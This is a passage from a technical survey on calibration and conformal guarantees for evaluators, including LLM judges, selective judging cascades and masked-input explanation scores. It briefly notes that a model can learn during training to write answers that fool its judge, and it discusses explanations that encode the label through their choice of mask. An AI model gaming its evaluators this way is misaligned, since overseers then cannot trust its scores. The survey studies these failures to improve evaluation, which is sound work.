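But ReCalX would not fix the noise-reading evaluator. Suppose ReCalX uses one temperature for all 211 masks that show at most two of the 20 inputs, and the evaluator gives the correct label probability 0.98 when both bits are visible. If all these masks are equally common, the best temperature is about 7, which lowers the 0.99 on noise to 0.66 and the 0.98 on the two bits to 0.63. The bad explanation still scores higher, at −0.42 against −0.46 for the good one. No strictly increasing function applied to the evaluator's probabilities on all these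 masks could reverse that order.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a medical classifier that changes its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of a brain scan are hidden. They fit a linear correction to the model's outputs on masked inputs, which improved the rankings from two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Fitting a separate correction for each masking rate reduced the bias further. They fit the correction to match the model's answer on the complete input rather than the true label. That is the right target for explaining the model, but it preserves the model's mistakes when the goal is to explain the disease.

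### Calibrated but uninformative

An evaluator that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but useless to most protocols. In the XOR example, it outputs 0.5 on every mask, so every explanation scores −0.69. In the restaurant example, it gives Ann no reason to be honest. In best-of-n selection, all candidates tie.

Multicalibration rules out this evaluator only if the groups have different base rates. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a bank that assigns everyone in a community its average chance of repayment is calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would repay. The error shows up only if those members are treated as a separate group.

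Recalibration can itself produce an imperfect evaluator. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling to language-model judges, the slope fell below 0.01 in 20.3 per cent of fits, so the corrected probability in those fits hardly depended on the judge's output.

### How well language-model judges are calibrated

Several studies find that language-model judges are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this for models current at the time, after testing 14 of them on the benchmark JudgeBench. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that developers therefore cannot tell confident verdicts from guesses, so they don't know which cases to send to people. Training on human feedback may contribute, since the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says it may make a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

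Afrin and Shihab measured what recalibration changes when a judge moves to a new task. Eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, stated the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. The researchers fitted each correction either on another task or on 16 labelled answers from the new one:

| Method | Labels from | ECE | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
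|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | another task | 0.281 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | another task | 0.349 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | another task | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | new task | 0.257 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | new task | 0.254 | −0.171 | 9% |

The last column gives the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score. Sixteen labels from the target task helped more than labels from another task. The remaining ECE is partly an artefact, because each test used only 24 answers.

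The best recalibration method lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 0.5. Most of the gain came from lowering the judges' confidence. They still ranked right answers above wrong ones only 61 per cent of the time, because temperature scaling cannot change a ranking.

Recalibration could improve better judges less and harm them more. The strongest judge tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.232 before recalibration. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened this by 0.052, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. This result comes from only one judge, but four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, and corrections from another task made them worse in 55 per cent of transfers.

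An old correction may fail on a new task even if the tested model is about equally accurate on both tasks. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, answers scored 0.25 on the old task are right a quarter of the time and those scored 0.75 are right three quarters of the time. On the new task the two frequencies are swapped. Accuracy is 50 per cent on both tasks, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. In their data, the difference in accuracy correlated only weakly with how well a correction transferred (0.25, or 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers).

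When a judge's confidence ranks cases in the wrong order, the protocol needs a new measure of confidence rather than recalibration. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence. They ran the judge repeatedly with different sets of example annotations in the prompt, then trained a small network on the resulting probabilities to rank cases where the judge agreed with people above cases where it didn't. The new measure ranked cases better and met target levels of agreement more often.

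## Conformal guarantees for evaluators

An evaluator's errors may have a predictable size even if nobody can correct its outputs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, measures those errors on a calibration set and puts a margin around each new output that is wide enough to contain the truth in, say, 90 per cent of cases. This guarantee holds for any evaluator, however inaccurate, but only on average over cases, and selection or a change in the data can break it.

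### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a judge marks essays from 0 to 100, and a developer wants a range around each mark that contains the mark an expert would give. The standard version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold back 99 essays that played no part in training the judge, and have experts mark them.
2. Compute the judge's error on each essay, meaning the distance between its mark and the expert's.
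3. Sort the errors. For an error level of 10 per cent, the 90th smallest is the cutoff.
4. For a new essay, report the judge's mark plus or minus the cutoff.

With n labelled cases and an error level of α, the position of the cutoff is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method assumes that the 99 essays and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. This holds if all 100 are drawn at random from one pile, but it may not hold if the 99 come from last year's exam and the new one from this year's.

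The proof assumes that the 100 essays are exchangeable, but not that the judge is accurate. The judge's errors on the essays are then exchangeable too, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90/100 it is among the 90 smallest, and then it is no larger than the cutoff. Ties can only raise the probability that it is within the cutoff.

A less accurate judge produces a wider range. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 marks, the range is about ±8 marks, and with a standard deviation of 20 it is about ±33. If a judge gives every essay 50 and the experts' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the range runs from about 5 to 95. That range contains the expert's mark 90 per cent of the time but provides almost no information about the essay.

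The 90 per cent is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 99 essays, the cutoff's long-run coverage varies from set to set around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A developer may end up with 87 per cent or 93 and can't tell which.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from misses to other kinds of loss. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never rise as a setting λ becomes more cautious. The rule picks the least cautious λ for which

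(sum of the losses on the n labelled cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added B allows for the worst possible result on the new case, so the expected loss on that case is at most α. In one test, a model marked which pixels in bowel images showed a polyp, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 10 per cent, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent.

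The proof compares the chosen λ with the one a developer would pick if the new case were also labelled. The chosen λ is at least as cautious, so its loss is no larger. This step fails if more caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B.

The error rate among a judge's accepted verdicts is a loss of this kind. It can rise under a stricter threshold, which discards right verdicts along with wrong ones. If a confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts 100 verdicts, 8 of them wrong, and a threshold of 0.9 accepts 40, 4 of them wrong, the stricter threshold raises the error rate from 8 to 10 per cent.

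### Judges that pass on difficult cases

In selective judging, the judge decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this to judges that pick the better of two answers. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

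P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The procedure starts at a high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it computes an upper limit on the error rate from the number of accepted cases and errors among them, and it stops when this limit exceeds α. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration cases passes with at most 14 errors. A threshold with no errors must accept at least 22 cases to pass.

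The guarantee still holds when many thresholds are tested in this way. The procedure can end at a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This is true even if confidence ranks the cases badly, although the procedure will then tend to stop early and decide few of them.

Jung and colleagues used a cascade of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1. On summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with a target of 90 per cent agreement, the cascade decided 55.7 per cent of cases and met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 random splits. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85 per cent, it decided 63.2 per cent and met the target in 91.0 per cent of splits. GPT-4 made only 17.5 per cent of those decisions. The cases the cascade left undecided were also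 harder for people, who agreed with one another less on them (0.815 on average) than on the cases it decided (0.902).

#### A less strict rule, and a gap in its proof

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim to decide more cases by controlling the error rate only on average over calibration sets. Their rule picks the highest level of uncertainty at which

errors among accepted cases ≤ α × number of accepted cases − 1.

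With 200 accepted cases and α = 0.1, this allows 19 errors instead of 14. Uncertainty is measured by asking the judge about each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averaging the two probabilities. A judge that merely favours whichever answer comes first then looks uncertain.

With a target of 90 per cent agreement, four judges averaged between 90.1 and 90.3 per cent on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the share of cases decided ranged from 24.6 per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, to 98.3 per cent, for a 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench. On the harder JudgeBench, the 7-billion-parameter judge decided only 2.3 per cent.

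However, the theorem behind SCOPE, that the error rate among accepted cases is at most α for exchangeable data, is wrong as stated. A counterexample is a judge that is wrong 15 per cent of the time whatever its confidence, with ten calibration cases and α = 0.1. The rule accepts every new case if the judge gets all ten calibration cases right, which happens in 20 per cent of draws, and otherwise accepts none. The error rate among accepted cases is therefore 15 per cent. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases at the chosen threshold, but the rule chose that threshold because the judge made few errors on the calibration cases there.

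No other rule could guarantee this for every judge. If confidence is uninformative, every accepted group has the judge's overall error rate, so only a rule that accepts nothing is safe. The guarantee of Jung and colleagues holds because it allows for an unlucky calibration set with probability δ. SCOPE's good results are real, but they depend on informative confidence and calibration sets of 1,000 cases.

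Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, supplies the missing term. It depends on stability, meaning how far the threshold moves when one calibration case drops out:

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which removing a single case shifts the threshold. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, a direct estimate of the instability was 0.006, and accuracy without a correction fell only slightly below 90 per cent. This term limits the excess error averaged over all cases, including those that the classifier passes on. Among accepted cases one must divide it by the share accepted, a step that the printed corollary omits. If the classifier accepts half the cases, 0.006 becomes 1.2 percentage points.

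The guarantee is weaker for general losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, when losses are bounded, choosing among m settings can add an excess of order √(ln m / n).

 

With 1,000 labelled cases and 101 settings, the explicit bound that Angelopoulos derives allows an excess of up to 7.5 percentage points.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) returns to the stricter kind of guarantee for judges that mark factual answers right or wrong. If the judge is unsure, the system searches the web and asks it again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches all pairs and keeps the one that decides the most cases. A stricter variant corrects for this search by dividing δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05,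 passing then requires 76 error-free cases instead of 14.

#### Confidence taken at face value

Jin and colleagues tested their learned confidence ranking inside the cascade method, with a target of 85 per cent agreement, 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1. Their simplest baseline had no calibration step and accepted a verdict whenever the judge's confidence was at least 0.85. On AlpacaEval and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, this baseline decided 72 to 81 per cent of cases and met the target in 0 per cent of 1,000 runs. On the other two datasets, it met the target in 13 to 36 per cent of runs.

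The learned ranking did better than every alternative. With one cascade, it met the target in at least 90 per cent of runs on only two of the four datasets, and with the other cascade it did so on none. Its best success rate on HH-RLHF was 51.6 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. But a fixed sequence of thresholds keeps its guarantee under any ranking, so poor ranking alone cannot explain a rate so far below 90 per cent. The way a cascade combines several thresholds may contribute. Runs in which no threshold passed may also contribute, if those count as failures.

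#### More than two candidates

When a judge chooses among ten answers, it spreads its probability over all of them, and its confidence in the top one becomes less reliable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the decision into two steps. The first uses split conformal prediction to make a shortlist. The "error" on a calibration case is the rank the judge gave to the answer people preferred. These errors determine a cutoff, and if it is 3, the shortlist is the judge's top three answers. The shortlist contains the preferred answer with probability at least 1 − α.

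The judge then decides only if its top-ranked answer leads the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate is at most ε among the decided cases in which the shortlist contains the preferred answer. Combined with the shortlist's guarantee, this gives agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81 per cent when ε and α are both 10 per cent. This combined bound also assumes that the shortlist doesn't omit the preferred answer more often when the judge's margin is large.

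With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method decided 64 to 72 per cent of cases on four datasets, with agreement averaging 88 to 90 per cent. Without a shortlist, the same judge and confidence measure decided 50 to 58 per cent. The reported success rates are harder to interpret. On TL;DR, the version without a shortlist averaged 85 per cent agreement with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That should put nearly every run above 81 per cent, yet the success rate was 76.4 per cent.

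The main results for the four methods are:

| Method | Data | Target agreement | Agreement reached | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade ending in GPT-4 | TL;DR | 90% | target met in 90.8% of runs | 55.7% |
| Cascade ending in GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena | 85% | 85.8% on average, target met in 91.0% of runs | 63.2% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 90% | 90.3% on average | 24.6% |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 90% | 90.2% on average | 54.3% |
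| Learned ranking, cascade ending in GPT-OSS-120B | AlpacaEval | 85% | target met in 94.8% of runs | 38.4% |
| Learned ranking, same cascade | HH-RLHF | 85% | target met in 51.6% of runs | 36.9% |
| Shortlist, GPT-OSS-120B | TL;DR, ten candidates | 81% | 89% on average, target met in 96.8% of runs | 70% |

### Interval scores from one judge or several

When a judge gives ratings instead of choosing between answers, conformal prediction can turn each rating into an interval. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of doing this for ratings from 1 to 5, using the probabilities the judge gave to each rating. They calibrated on half of each dataset and aimed for 90 per cent coverage.

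The width of the intervals varied greatly with the question. With GPT-4o mini as the judge of news summaries, one method's intervals were 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 points wide for coherence, with coverage close to 90 per cent for both. On four reasoning datasets, another method's intervals covered the human rating at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale only four points long.

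Some intervals were too narrow, and one method's covered only 69 per cent of human ratings on a reading-comprehension dataset. Split conformal prediction cannot fall that far short of its target coverage on average over random splits, so some step must have broken exchangeability. Fitting a model and measuring its errors on the same cases would break it, for example.

Because ratings are whole numbers, Sheng and colleagues also round the ends of each interval. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 can shrink to the single rating 3 without losing coverage, since 3 is the only whole number inside it. It can also be widened to 2 through 4 as a precaution.

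*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines intervals from three judges by taking a weighted average of their endpoints. The combined intervals have no guarantee of their own, even if each judge's intervals do, so Liu holds back a further tenth of the data, measures how far the human ratings fall outside the combined intervals, and widens all the intervals accordingly. The usual proof then applies, with the panel treated as a single evaluator.

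This final step handles shared errors better than measuring an ensemble's disagreement does. Suppose all three judges rate an answer between 3.5 and 4.5, and people often give such answers a 3. Comparing the judges' ratings with the human ratings reveals the error even though the judges agree, and the intervals widen by half a point. This step requires more labels. A tenth of a 200-case dataset is 20 cases, and with so few, the coverage of a particular set of intervals varies by about six percentage points around its average.

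### Coverage for each individual case

Like any error-rate guarantee, 90 per cent coverage can hide complete failure on a minority of cases, such as the hardest tenth.

If the inputs are continuous, no method can give useful intervals with 90 per cent coverage on every individual case without making assumptions. The calibration set almost certainly contains no case identical to a given input, so the true ratings in a tiny region around that input could be anything without visibly changing the data. To guarantee coverage, the interval there must include each possible rating at least 90 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to every input, so the intervals are too wide to be useful anywhere.

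Developers can instead guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance by finding a separate cutoff for each. At the 10 per cent level, each group needs at least nine labelled cases, and with exactly nine, the cutoff is the largest error among them. Groups with fewer cases get an interval that covers the whole scale.

### Coverage after selection

Suppose ten candidates each have a 90 per cent interval, and misses are independent. The chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A protocol that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to choose one that the evaluator overrated, so the chosen candidate's interval is more likely to miss.

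In the earlier example of best-of-n selection, quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, so the 90 per cent interval is the score ±1.64. That interval contains the true quality about 75 per cent of the time for the highest scorer of ten candidates, but only about 20 per cent of the time for the highest scorer of 1,000.

One remedy is to widen every interval until all of them probably hold at once. For ten candidates, this requires 99 per cent intervals, which need at least 99 labelled cases. For 1,000 candidates, it requires 99.99 per cent intervals and at least 9,999 labelled cases.

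Calibrating on winners usually takes less labeling. The developer runs the whole selection on 99 separate problems, has people label only the winning candidates, and computes the cutoff from the evaluator's errors on those candidates. A new winner is then exchangeable with the old ones if the new problem comes from the same source and the selection rule and number of candidates stay the same. The interval will be wide, or shifted downwards if the errors are signed, because it reflects how much selection inflates the score.

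### Coverage when the data change

Suppose a cutoff covers 97.5 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones. If 80 per cent of the calibration cases are easy, average coverage on them is 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the new cases are easy, average coverage falls to 67.5 per cent. Prediction-powered inference is also vulnerable to this kind of change in the mix of cases.

The standard correction weights each calibration case by the share of such cases in the new data divided by their share in the calibration data. Here easy cases get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard ones 0.8/0.2 = 4. The guarantee holds again if the weights are exact.

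In practice someone has to estimate the weights, usually with a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. That classifier is a second evaluator, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy. Coverage can fall short by as much as the total variation distance between the true mix of new cases and the mix the weights imply. If the weights imply that 50 per cent of new cases are hard when the true share is 80 per cent, the distance is 0.3, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 90 to 60 per cent.

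Weights also correct only for a change in how often each kind of input occurs. They don't help if the judge starts making different errors on the same kind of input, or if a model learns during training to write answers that fool the judge. But some shifts do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of models and tested on answers from others, the cascade still met its targets more than 90 per cent of the time.

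### Masked-input scores

Nobody appears to have published a conformal guarantee for EVAL-X or STRIPE-X scores. The method would be easy to apply to a fixed mask. The developer shows the evaluator 99 labelled cases through that mask and records the error on each, which is the negative log of the probability the evaluator gives to the true label. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose error is at or below the cutoff.

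The evaluator from the XOR example outputs 0.99 for label 1 whenever only noise A is visible. Over all inputs, the label is 0 about half the time, so the 90th smallest error is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. The prediction set then contains both labels, which correctly shows that the noise is useless as evidence. Calibrating over random masks would miss this, for the same reason that validating on them did.

However, an explanation method doesn't apply a given mask to every input. The bad explanation shows noise A only when the label is 1, so the inputs that receive this mask are not exchangeable with the full set of inputs under the same mask. Calibrating only on the inputs that receive it brings back the co-adaptation trap. Every error is then −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and the prediction set contains only label 1. That set is valid for future explanations by the same method, but it is small because the choice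 of mask reveals the label.

A conformal bound could therefore certify how well someone who knows the method can predict the label from its explanations, but not that the visible values are what makes the prediction possible.

It also could not certify the score that an exact evaluator would give. That score depends on the true probability of the label given the visible values, and a prediction set gives little information about this probability. At an error level of 20 per cent, the set contains both labels whether their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.79 and 0.21, but an exact evaluator's average log score would be −0.69 in the first case and −0.51 in the second.

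Weights could restore exchangeability for a non-encoding explanation. Given the visible values, the label is independent of whether the method chose the mask, so the inputs for which the method chooses a given mask differ from all inputs only in how often each set of visible values occurs. The correct weight is the probability that the method chooses this mask given the visible values. One of the two classifiers that STRIPE-X trains for its encoding penalty estimates this probability, so that classifier's errors would affect the bound.

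For an encoding explanation, no such weights exist, because the relation between the visible values and the label is itself different among the chosen inputs. Checking whether coverage drops on those inputs can miss encoding. In the XOR example, coverage rises, because the two-label set that comes from calibrating on all inputs always contains the true label.
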